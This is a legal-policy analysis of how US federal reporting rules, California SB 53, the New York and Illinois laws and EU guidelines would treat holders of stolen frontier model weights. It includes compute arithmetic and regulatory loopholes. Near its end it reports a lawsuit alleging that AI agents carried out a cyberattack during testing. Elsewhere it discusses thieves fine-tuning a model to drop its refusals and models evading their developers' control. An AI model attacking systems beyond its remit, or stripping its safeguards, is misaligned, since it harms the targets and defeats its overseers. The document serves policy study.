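The order required companies that developed models, or intended to, to inform the government about three topics: (A) their training activities and how they protected them, (B) the "ownership and possession of the model weights", and (C) the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. All three items depend grammatically on the opening words about developers, so item (B) put no duty on someone who only held the weights, such as a thief.

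Item (B) does cover the weights of "any" dual-use foundation models, not just the developer's own. The order could therefore have required a thief to disclose stolen weights if the thief was itself a frontier lab. For example, a US lab with a qualifying training run of its own would have had to report to Commerce as a developer, and if it had stolen a rival's weights, its possession of them would have fallen within item (B).

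| | Models | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports under the order | Companies | Companies, individuals and other organisations |
| What triggers the order's duty | Developing, or showing an intent to develop | Acquiring, developing or possessing |
| What triggers the proposed rule's duty | A training run above 10^26 operations | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession |
| Place of the weights | A topic for the developer's report | Not mentioned in the order; a topic for follow-up questions under the rule |

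Commerce later explained that it was interested in hardware because it wanted to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the computing hardware to do so. On this reasoning, a company with the chips but no model is a potential developer, while one with a finished model but few chips is only a user. That makes sense if training is the only way to get a frontier model, an assumption also behind the order's separate plan for American cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs.

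### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the regulations under which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveys American industry. A "covered U.S. person" would have had to notify the Bureau about conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or about "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

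For models, Commerce's proposal replaced the order's vague term "developing" with a measurable event, a training run. A regulator might have argued that "developing" covers a company that turns stolen weights into a product, but could hardly have argued that copying a file is a training run. Using the model would not have counted either, because the proposal defines training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", and ordinary inference does not change the weights.

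For clusters, Commerce raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained mainly on biological sequences to a separate survey.

The term "covered U.S. person" includes US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. It does not include foreign companies, even those with thousands of American customers. The law firm Steptoe noted that the definition mentions branches but not subsidiaries, which suggests that a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of a US company would not have been covered. If so, an American holder of model weights could have placed them, along with a large cluster, in a company abroad.

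The proposed rule defined "company" to include a "legal successor", which is the closest it came to addressing someone who takes over another company's model. That would cover a firm that merges with a developer, but not a thief, who gets the model file without taking on any of the developer's legal obligations.

Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and would have had to include activities planned for the next six months. They could be short emails. The Bureau would then have sent questions asking for details, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

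The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. It reasoned that the rule would not affect small businesses because they lack the necessary computing power. That was correct for developers and cluster owners, but it also meant that the rule would not have covered a small business with a stolen frontier model.

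### A holder with a large cluster

An A100 chip performs about 3.1×10^14 operations per second at full speed, so a cluster at the threshold would contain

10^20 ÷ (3.1×10^14) ≈ 320,000 A100s.

Such a cluster could in theory complete a 10^26 training run in 10^6 seconds, or less than twelve days, which explains why Commerce wanted to know about it. Running a stolen model takes far less computing power. The sixteen chips that hold the model in the worked case have one twenty-thousandth of the threshold capacity. Generating a trillion tokens in a year would take a few hundred chips, with about a thousandth of that capacity. A cluster at the threshold could generate the same number of tokens in about nine hours.

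So the cluster trigger would have caught a holder only if it already was, or was about to become, one of the largest owners of computing power in the country. If the US company with the leaked copy were a big technology firm of this kind that had never trained a frontier model, and it acquired a qualifying cluster in May to run AI services, its notice would have been due on 15 July. It would have had to report the cluster even though it planned no training, because the threshold was based on the cluster's computing capacity rather than its use.

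If the Bureau had sent its questions on 1 August, the company would have had to answer by 31 August. Under the proposed section 702.7(b)(2), the questions "must address" four topics. One is the ownership and possession of the weights of any dual-use foundation models, and the measures protecting them, so the company would have had to report that it possessed the weights of a model that another company owned. Another is activities or risks "that present concerns to U.S. national security", a description that also fits a leaked frontier model. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, stressed that the Bureau could go beyond the listed topics, so it could also have asked the company whether it held any model that it had not trained.

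The company could have argued that it did not have to answer the questions about weights because they were meant only for companies that train models. Commerce stated in its explanatory notes in the Federal Register that cluster owners had duties concerning training, weights and test results "to the extent that" they were also developing dual-use foundation models. The order itself required cluster owners to report only the acquisition, the cluster's existence and location, and its computing power.

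The rule's wording, however, does not distinguish between the two triggers, and it requires the Bureau to put questions on all four topics to anyone who has sent a notice. Regulatory text normally prevails over its introductory notes, so the company would probably have had to answer. This outcome looks more like a drafting accident than a plan to find stolen models, and Commerce might well have removed it from a final version.

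The company might also never have had to mention the leaked weights if they reached it in November, after it had answered the August questions. It would have had no new training run or cluster to report, and under the text of the rule it could have kept confirming this each quarter. The explanatory notes again differ from the text, but this time they are stricter, because they describe companies confirming that nothing in their last report has changed. A company that already owned its cluster when the rule began could also have argued that it was not "coming into possession" of anything. The order's word "possess" would have ruled out that argument.

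The proposal left open whether a company that rents a cluster possesses it. The cloud provider that owns the machines certainly does, but it may not know that a stolen model is stored on them.

If the company had disclosed the weights, the Bureau could have done little with the answer under this rule. Steptoe pointed out that the proposal let the Bureau collect information but not order any particular measures. The regulations also treat survey answers as confidential unless a senior official decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. Still, a federal agency would have learned where a copy was, which neither trigger was designed to achieve.

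### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before that deadline, the Bureau issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The survey was the only compulsory collection the department carried out under section 4.2(a). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls it a pilot.

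Unlike a standing rule, a survey places the duty to answer on the person who receives it, according to the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security reproduces for recipients. The Bureau chose the recipients in January 2024 because it thought they were developers, so a holder that had kept its stolen copy secret would not have received a survey. A holder that did receive one could request an exemption because it had no physical presence in the United States or had been in business for less than a year. A front company set up to exploit stolen weights might meet both conditions, though the Bureau may refuse the request.

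Anyone who wilfully fails to answer a request faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the Bureau can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. Commerce did not propose to rewrite these penalties to cover people who fail to send the first notice, so a prosecutor would probably have had to rely on the underlying statute against a cluster owner who never sent one.

### The Defense Production Act

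That statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means, as far as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Presidents have delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to the Bureau.

Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* predicted that attention would soon turn to whether a president could compel such disclosures by executive order. Critics, including the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation in its comment on the proposed rule, said the Act was for emergencies and military production. Past governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including a 1994 study of artificial intelligence, whereas under this rule the government would have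 collected information indefinitely.

Bullock thought the legal objection was weak. Nothing in section 705 limits it to single surveys, Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" to include critical infrastructure and homeland security, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes that had little to do with weapons, such as supplying California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000–2001. The text of the law seems to support Bullock, though no court ever ruled on the rule. The companies that would have had to report did not object in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on what the Bureau could collect and how it could use the information.

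The words "any person" matter for stolen models because they cover more than developers. The White House and Commerce, not Congress, limited reporting to companies that train models or own the hardware to train them. One of Commerce's reasons for collecting information was to make sure that safeguards were in place against "the theft or misuse" of models by foreign adversaries and non-state actors. It treated theft as something for developers to prevent, so it directed its questions to them.

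The statute's wording would allow the Bureau to survey suspected holders instead. A study of who in American industry is using leaked frontier models would have a plausible link to national defence. The link would be weaker if the real aim was to trace stolen property, which is normally the job of criminal investigators.

The power may lapse, because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January to 30 September 2026. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, then reported a new expiry date in December. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but that the Senate had no companion bill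 by August.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* records the revocation and reproduces Executive Order 14179.

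Commerce had not finished its rule by then. Bullock had expected the Bureau to adopt an amended version soon unless the next administration changed course, and the administration did change course. eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of the regulations, shows that on 20 July 2026 the part on industry surveys still ended at section 702.6. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not enacted. The Trump administration's June 2026 order on frontier models calls for a voluntary framework.

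The Bureau can still send a compulsory questionnaire under the older survey regulations as long as the Defense Production Act is in force. But the instruction to collect reports on frontier models is gone, and so is the proposed duty on companies to report without being asked.

### What the three holders would have had to report

Neither the order nor the proposed rule would have required the foreign intelligence service to report anything about its copy. The service developed no model, and a foreign government agency is not a covered U.S. person, so the proposed rule would not have applied even if the service had an enormous cluster at home. The order's clause on clusters covers "other organizations or entities", which is literally broad enough to include such an agency, but Commerce had no realistic way to make a foreign intelligence service answer a survey.

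The foreign seller would also have had nothing to report. Selling model access to Californians would not have triggered reporting under either document. Any US subsidiary it set up would have been a covered U.S. person, but would have had to notify the Bureau only if it conducted a qualifying training run or acquired a qualifying cluster.

Of the three companies, only the US one was clearly a person covered by the proposed rule. In the worked case, it still had no reportable activity, because it trained nothing and needed at most a few hundred chips. It would have had to send a notice only if it had also acquired a cluster about a thousand times larger. On the better reading of the text, it would then have had to answer questions about the weights.

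## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it

Now that the federal order is gone, the only American laws that use a threshold of 10^26 operations are state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its definitions, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

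All three laws regulate the person who trained the model. Almost none of their duties apply to someone who only has the weights, although regulators in New York and Illinois could argue that a loosely drafted penalty clause covers that person.

### The definitions in section 22757.11

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines the model and the developer separately. A "foundation model" is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

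A "frontier developer" must be a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" at least the qualifying amount of computing power to train it.

Here is how the definitions apply to someone who copies the model in the worked case and only runs it:

1. The copy is a foundation model, because it has the same weights and abilities as the original.
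2. Its training was above the threshold, and the definition doesn't mention who did the training, so the copy is a frontier model whoever has it.
3. The holder has not trained the model. Copying a file leaves every weight as it was.
4. The holder has not initiated the training either, because the run was over before the theft. This phrase covers a developer whose run is still under way.
5. The holder has used no computing power to train the model, only to run it.
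6. The holder does not intend to use any computing power for training, because it wants the model as it is.

The holder therefore fails both conditions, when failing one would have been enough. The condition about the person's own computing power matters because it blocks the obvious way of stretching the other one. The EU Act's verb "develops" leaves a regulator some room for a broad reading. A California prosecutor who read "trained" just as broadly would still have to show how much training compute the holder used, and the answer would be none. (Further training on the stolen weights could change this result, because the threshold also counts fine-tuning of an existing model.)

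Like a thief, a company that had never trained a model would not become a frontier developer by buying a bankrupt lab's weights. This suggests that California's lawmakers left thieves out unintentionally, because they assumed that whoever has a frontier model also trained it.

### A thief that already trains frontier models

The result changes if the thief is a frontier lab. A company that has trained its own model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and it remains one when it handles somebody else's model.

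Several of SB 53's duties would then extend to the stolen copy. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model", and that phrase does not require the developer to have trained the model. Other duties concern "its frontier models", and the lab might argue that a stolen model is not its own. A regulator could answer that "its" often describes what a company has and uses, as in "a firm and its rented offices". The regulator's reading seems better, since the lab's reading would reward it for stealing the model.

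Unlike the 2023 executive order, SB 53 does not require developers to report which models' weights they hold. A lab that stole a rival's model to study it, and never deployed it, would not have to disclose the model unless it came up in the lab's assessments of risks from internal use.

### Duties and the revenue test

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final vote, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and respect the law's whistleblower protections.

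A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, who outside the company checks its work and how it secures unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, and about every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

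The revenue test applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales could run a leaked copy of a frontier model without being a frontier developer, large or small.

If California did treat the foreign seller as a frontier developer, the seller would have much less trouble complying than it would in the EU. A thief could quickly write the basic transparency report, which has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.

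A seller with revenues below $500 million would have to publish the report but might not do so, because the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. They face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. They also removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, which could perhaps have been used to cover holders of stolen models without a new statute.

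The California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and sends recommendations to the Legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, and whether people can tell whether they are covered before they begin to train or deploy a model. But its review of "frontier developer" is meant to keep the term fitted to developers "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development. A company that has stolen its only model is not at that frontier, so the department has little reason to recommend covering it.

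### Catastrophic risk and insecure storage

SB 53 also ties "catastrophic risk" to the conduct of a frontier developer. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

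In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Suppose the foreign seller's chatbot helps a customer release a pathogen that kills 60 people. The seller's use and deployment of the model do not count, because the seller is not a frontier developer. The deaths can fall under the definition only through something the original developer did, most obviously the way it stored the weights.

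The word "storage" strongly supports this argument. Storing weights can contribute to mass deaths mainly if someone steals them or the model escapes, so the word would add little if theft were excluded. The rules on frameworks also support this reading, because a framework exists to manage catastrophic risk and must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". Lawmakers evidently had theft in mind when they thought about catastrophic risk, even though they did not think of the thief as someone to regulate.

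If the original developer left the weights on a poorly protected server, the thief's later harm probably counts. The definition requires only a foreseeable risk and a material contribution, and a frontier lab can hardly claim it never expected anyone to want its weights. The developer could object that two deliberate crimes, the theft and the attack, came between its storage of the weights and the deaths, and courts are often reluctant to trace responsibility through other people's crimes. This objection is stronger if the lab's security was excellent and the attackers were exceptionally good, because it is then harder to say that the storage contributed much.

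The list of incidents still excludes some serious harm. A cyberattack is on the list if officers of the foreign intelligence service give a stolen model a target and leave it to work alone. If they direct the model through each step, they supply human oversight, and the attack is excluded however much damage it does. Another exclusion covers information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the public source is something other than a foundation model. The original developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers by showing that another leaked model gives the same ones.

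The duties fall on the original developer, and the thief does not have to assess or publish anything. If the original developer is a large one, it must account for theft in its framework and risk assessments.

### The New York and Illinois texts

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendments brought the act close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

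Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the law's main addition as a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

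The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including "storage". The table lists the differences that could matter to a holder.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | "has trained, or initiated the training of" | Same words as California | "trains, or initiates the training of" |
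| Compute that the person must use | "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations | Same words as California | Trains "using computing power" above 10^26 operations |
| Meaning of "person" | No definition in section 22757.11 | Nongovernmental only | Nongovernmental only |
| Link to the state | None in the definitions | Model "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York | In the registration section only |
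| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois law's present tense and shorter wording don't help a regulator against someone who only runs a stolen copy of a model, because that person trains nothing. These differences could matter if the person also does some training.

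Under section 1425, New York's act "shall only apply" to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A stolen copy that runs in a Manhattan data centre, or answers questions from customers in Buffalo, is plainly operating in New York. But section 1425 only limits duties that other sections create, and those sections put the duties on frontier developers.

The phrase could even impose duties on the victim of a theft. If a developer has kept its model entirely out of New York and a thief sells access to it there, the model is operating in New York, and the developer's duties for it arguably begin. The developer could reply that the thief's copy is a separate model, but the same definitions classify a model as frontier by its training history, which both copies share. The problem is mostly theoretical, since large developers do business in New York anyway.

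### The penalty for "any person"

New York and Illinois also require registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement giving its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It must renew the statement regularly and whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Legislators in both states therefore considered that a model might change hands, but only through a transfer of ownership, which does not happen in a theft.

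The penalty for failing to register is worded much more broadly than the duty to register. In both states it applies if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" without a current disclosure. The state can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is enough to matter to a small company.

This arguably applies to thieves. The surrounding provisions refer to a "large frontier developer", so the switch to "any person" looks deliberate. Neither state defines a "large frontier model", but the phrase could naturally mean a frontier model made by a large frontier developer, which would include a stolen copy. The Illinois General Assembly also kept both phrases when it made small changes to New York's sentence.

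The case against is stronger. The penalty applies to operating without a disclosure filed "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The state can also collect unpaid contributions to the scheme's running costs, which only those developers owe. A thief might also argue that a current disclosure exists because the victim filed one.

New York's version is also careless about scope. The duty to register covers models operating "in whole or in part" in the state, while the penalty covers only those operating "in part". Read literally, the penalty would not apply to a company that ran its model entirely within New York. A court would be unwise to read a sentence drafted this carelessly as regulating a new class of people.

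New York's supervising office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules to implement the act and could define "large frontier model". It would have more difficulty requiring anyone other than a large frontier developer to register, because the statute puts that duty only on large frontier developers.

### The three holders

The New York and Illinois laws don't cover the foreign intelligence service, whether or not it has trained a model. Both define "person" with a list of businesses and groups that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization", which excludes a government agency. California's section doesn't define the word, but it doesn't cover the service either, because the service has trained nothing. If the service set up a front company to sell access, the company would be a person in New York and Illinois, but still not a frontier developer.

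California's law does not cover the foreign seller because the seller did not train the model, so it does not have to publish a transparency report or report incidents. Being foreign would not by itself exempt it, since the law's definitions cover a person who trains a frontier model anywhere, and regular sales to Californians would normally give the state's courts authority over the seller. If the seller also has customers in New York or Illinois, the daily penalty is a possible but doubtful basis for action, and a state would struggle to collect it from a company with no American assets.

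The US company is the easiest of the three for a state to reach, but it has no obligations under SB 53. If its engineers ran the model in New York or Illinois, it would be the most practical target for the daily penalty, because operating a model is enough for that clause to apply and the company has assets to seize. Under the narrow reading, the penalty still would not apply to it.

Employees of a company that uses leaked weights but is not a frontier developer have weaker whistleblower protection than a frontier developer's employees. SB 53's special whistleblower rules protect staff who work on critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. An engineer who tells the Attorney General that the company is using leaked weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken some law.

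### State law that does not depend on training

California also has older laws that apply to businesses generally. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out during testing. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those two laws apply regardless of who trained a model or how much compute they used, so the state could bring a similar suit against someone who caused comparable harm with a stolen copy.

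These laws do not replace a reporting duty. The Attorney General learned of the OpenAI attack after it happened, and the complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information. If someone secretly held a stolen model, the state would first have to find out that the copy existed.

Cities could not easily fill the gap, because SB 53 overrides local regulation of frontier models and Illinois reserves such regulation to the state.

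### Federal proposals to override state laws

Congress is considering proposals that could replace all three statutes. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 23 July, Obernolte and others introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which turned part of a broader proposal into its own bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal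 government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Overriding SB 53 and the laws modelled on it would barely weaken regulators' power over stolen models, because those laws hardly apply to someone who holds one. The FRONTIER Act bases its requirements on the developer's size, so it would probably not cover such a holder either. Its definitions could still matter in California, because the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition consistent with SB 53's purposes.

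The Senate draft's blocking power might do more, because a stolen copy is at least as dangerous as the original and an order against a model need not depend on who trained it. The government would still need a person or company to receive the order. If Congress overrode only state laws written for AI, California could still sue someone holding a stolen copy for causing a public nuisance. A broader override might prevent such a suit.

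## When further training makes the holder of stolen weights a regulated developer

The three holders have so far run their copies without changing them, but many holders would want to modify theirs. The foreign seller might train the model to stop refusing certain requests, and the US company might train it on the company's own code and documents. Each would then be performing its own training operations, which can count toward a compute threshold.

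On one reading of California's law, fine-tuning that costs a few thousand dollars could make a holder of stolen weights a regulated developer. On another, the holder would have to spend about $70 million on further training, at 2024 chip prices. In the EU, the amount of training required depends partly on what the holder knows about the model's past.

### The EU's one-third rule

A thief who modifies a stolen model easily fits the EU category of downstream modifier. The European Commission uses the term for someone who changes a model, is distinct from the original provider and does not act on its behalf. Paragraphs 60 to 71 of its guidelines do not make permission a condition. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the rule applies only to modifiers who are independent of the original provider. If the original provider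 trains its model further, it is still the same model.

Modification also removes the main doubts about whether a thief can be a provider. Someone who only resells a copy has not developed the model and may not be the first to sell it. But if the law treats the modified version as a new model, a thief who modifies the weights and sells the result is both the developer and the first seller of that model.

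The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked case, the test is

(3×10^26) ÷ 3 = 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose the foreign seller trains its copy with another 5×10^24 FLOP. By the 6ND formula, this is about 1.7 trillion tokens of further training, which would cost about $3.5 million at 2024 prices. This is still only a twentieth of the compute the test requires, so the seller does not become a provider.

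Paragraph 64 sets a fallback threshold for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. The same 5×10^24 FLOP exceeds this by half, so the seller is a provider.

The European Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. The fallback does not adjust for model size. It treats a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP as if it had only just reached the EU threshold, so one-thirtieth as much further training is enough to make the holder a regulated developer.

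Whether the holder crosses the threshold also depends on which compute counts. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission's annex on training compute counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model writes), unless the data is publicly accessible. Suppose the seller has the stolen model write a trillion tokens and then trains it on all of them. The training takes 3×10^24 FLOP, just under the fallback threshold. Writing the tokens takes another 10^24 FLOP, so the total is 4×10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

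A seller that becomes a provider in this way can comply more easily than one that sells an unmodified copy. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification, which it can describe because it did the work. But the modified model inherits the original's systemic-risk status, so the seller must also notify the Commission and meet the duties on testing, security and incidents.

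### What the holder knows about the original run

A thief who copied the developer's training records along with the weights knows how much compute the original training used, so the threshold is 10^26. A holder who knows which model it has might find a public estimate, but such estimates are rarely accurate to within the 30% specified in the Commission's annex.

The hardest case is a holder with an unlabelled file of weights. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), written by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two methods of estimating training compute, and both need records that the file does not contain.

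The holder may not need the exact figure, however. Its 5×10^24 FLOP is more than a third of the original only if the original was below 1.5×10^25. For a model of this size, that would mean fewer than

1.5×10^25 ÷ (6 × 5×10^11) = 5×10^12 tokens,

or ten per parameter. Erben and colleagues put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8×10^25 FLOP by the same formula, which implies nearly forty tokens per parameter. A frontier developer would be unlikely to stop at ten, so the holder can be fairly confident that it is under the one-third test.

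The test in paragraph 64 is whether the modifier can estimate the original figure. On a literal reading, a lower limit fails this test because it is not a figure with a 30% margin, so the fallback applies. This reading is weak, because the figure is needed only for a comparison that the lower limit already settles, but the Commission could insist on it.

A thief that relies on the true figure would also have to admit to having a stolen model, because it would need to identify the model to show that the original run used 3×10^26 FLOP. The Commission may already know the figure from the original developer's notification, but paragraph 64 depends on what the modifier knows. If the Commission told the thief the figure, the thief's compute threshold would rise thirtyfold.

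### What a regulator could check

Erben and colleagues describe several ways to verify a declared compute total. A regulator can compare the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, which normally agree within a factor of 2. A difference of more than a factor of 10 would suggest false reporting. The regulator can also ask cloud companies how many chips a customer used and for how long. To find undeclared training runs, it could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keep a map of big clusters, and protect whistleblowers.

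The regulator can also use scaling laws, which link a model's test results to its pre-training compute, to estimate how much compute went into a model. This would be useful against a thief who poses as an ordinary small developer. If a seller claims to have built its model from scratch with 5×10^24 FLOP, but the model performs like one trained with sixty times as much, the regulator has good reason to investigate.

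A regulator can't infer the size of the modification from the model's performance, because the extra 5×10^24 FLOP is less than 2% of the total training compute, far below the error in any such estimate. The regulator would need records from the seller or its cloud company. About 500 A100s running at full speed could do the work in a year. That is too few to stand out on a map of large clusters, and the seller could split the job among several cloud companies. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

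### Small changes with large effects

Compute is a poor measure of some of the changes a thief would most want to make. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a standard mathematics test after further training using about 2% of the original compute. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could greatly increase the risk even if it adds no ability.

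The Commission could argue that a thief who removes safeguards becomes a provider however little compute this takes, because its underlying test is whether the model changes significantly, including in systemic risk, and it calls the one-third figure only "indicative". The argument has merit, but the Commission lists exceptions to its other indicative figure, the 10^23 FLOP that normally marks a model as general-purpose, and gives none for the one-third figure. A modifier that had relied on the one-third figure could fairly object if the Commission fined it.

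Others have proposed a lower figure. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked for the smallest increase in training compute that reliably improves a model's general abilities. Using data from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments on scaling, they put random variation in a model's prediction error at about 1% and therefore required an improvement of 2%. In those experiments, error fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, so a 2% improvement takes

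0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute. They rounded the 14.4% increase up to 15% and recommended that US regulators count fine-tuning above that level. For the model in the worked case, 15% is 4.5×10^25 FLOP, less than half the EU test.

Pistillo and Villalobos were mainly concerned with developers trying to stay below a threshold, but a thief whose stolen model is already above it could also use one of the loopholes they describe. In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to an existing model and trains the enlarged version, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute that a new model of that size would need. If the largest saving held for frontier models, a thief could match a new 4×10^26 FLOP training run with 9.6×10^25 FLOP, just under the EU's test of 10^26. The experiments used far smaller models, so this is only a possibility. Paragraphs 60 to 71 leave open whether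 successive modifications are counted together.

### SB 53's fine-tuning clause

Under California's definition, a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model and used a qualifying amount of computing power to do so. Someone who fine-tunes the stolen model has trained it in the ordinary sense of the word, so the dispute is over which computing power counts toward that amount.

The definition in section 22757.11, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires as much computing power "as would meet the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)". Subdivision (i) sets the figure at 10^26 and includes in the total "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

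On the narrow reading, subdivision (i) explains how to add up a model's total, but the person must still have used more than 10^26 operations of its own. The seller used 5×10^24, only a twentieth of that. On the broad reading, the original run is part of the specifications, so it counts towards the person's total. The seller's total is then 3.05×10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer. Anyone else who materially changes the model by fine-tuning it is also a frontier developer, however little compute they use.

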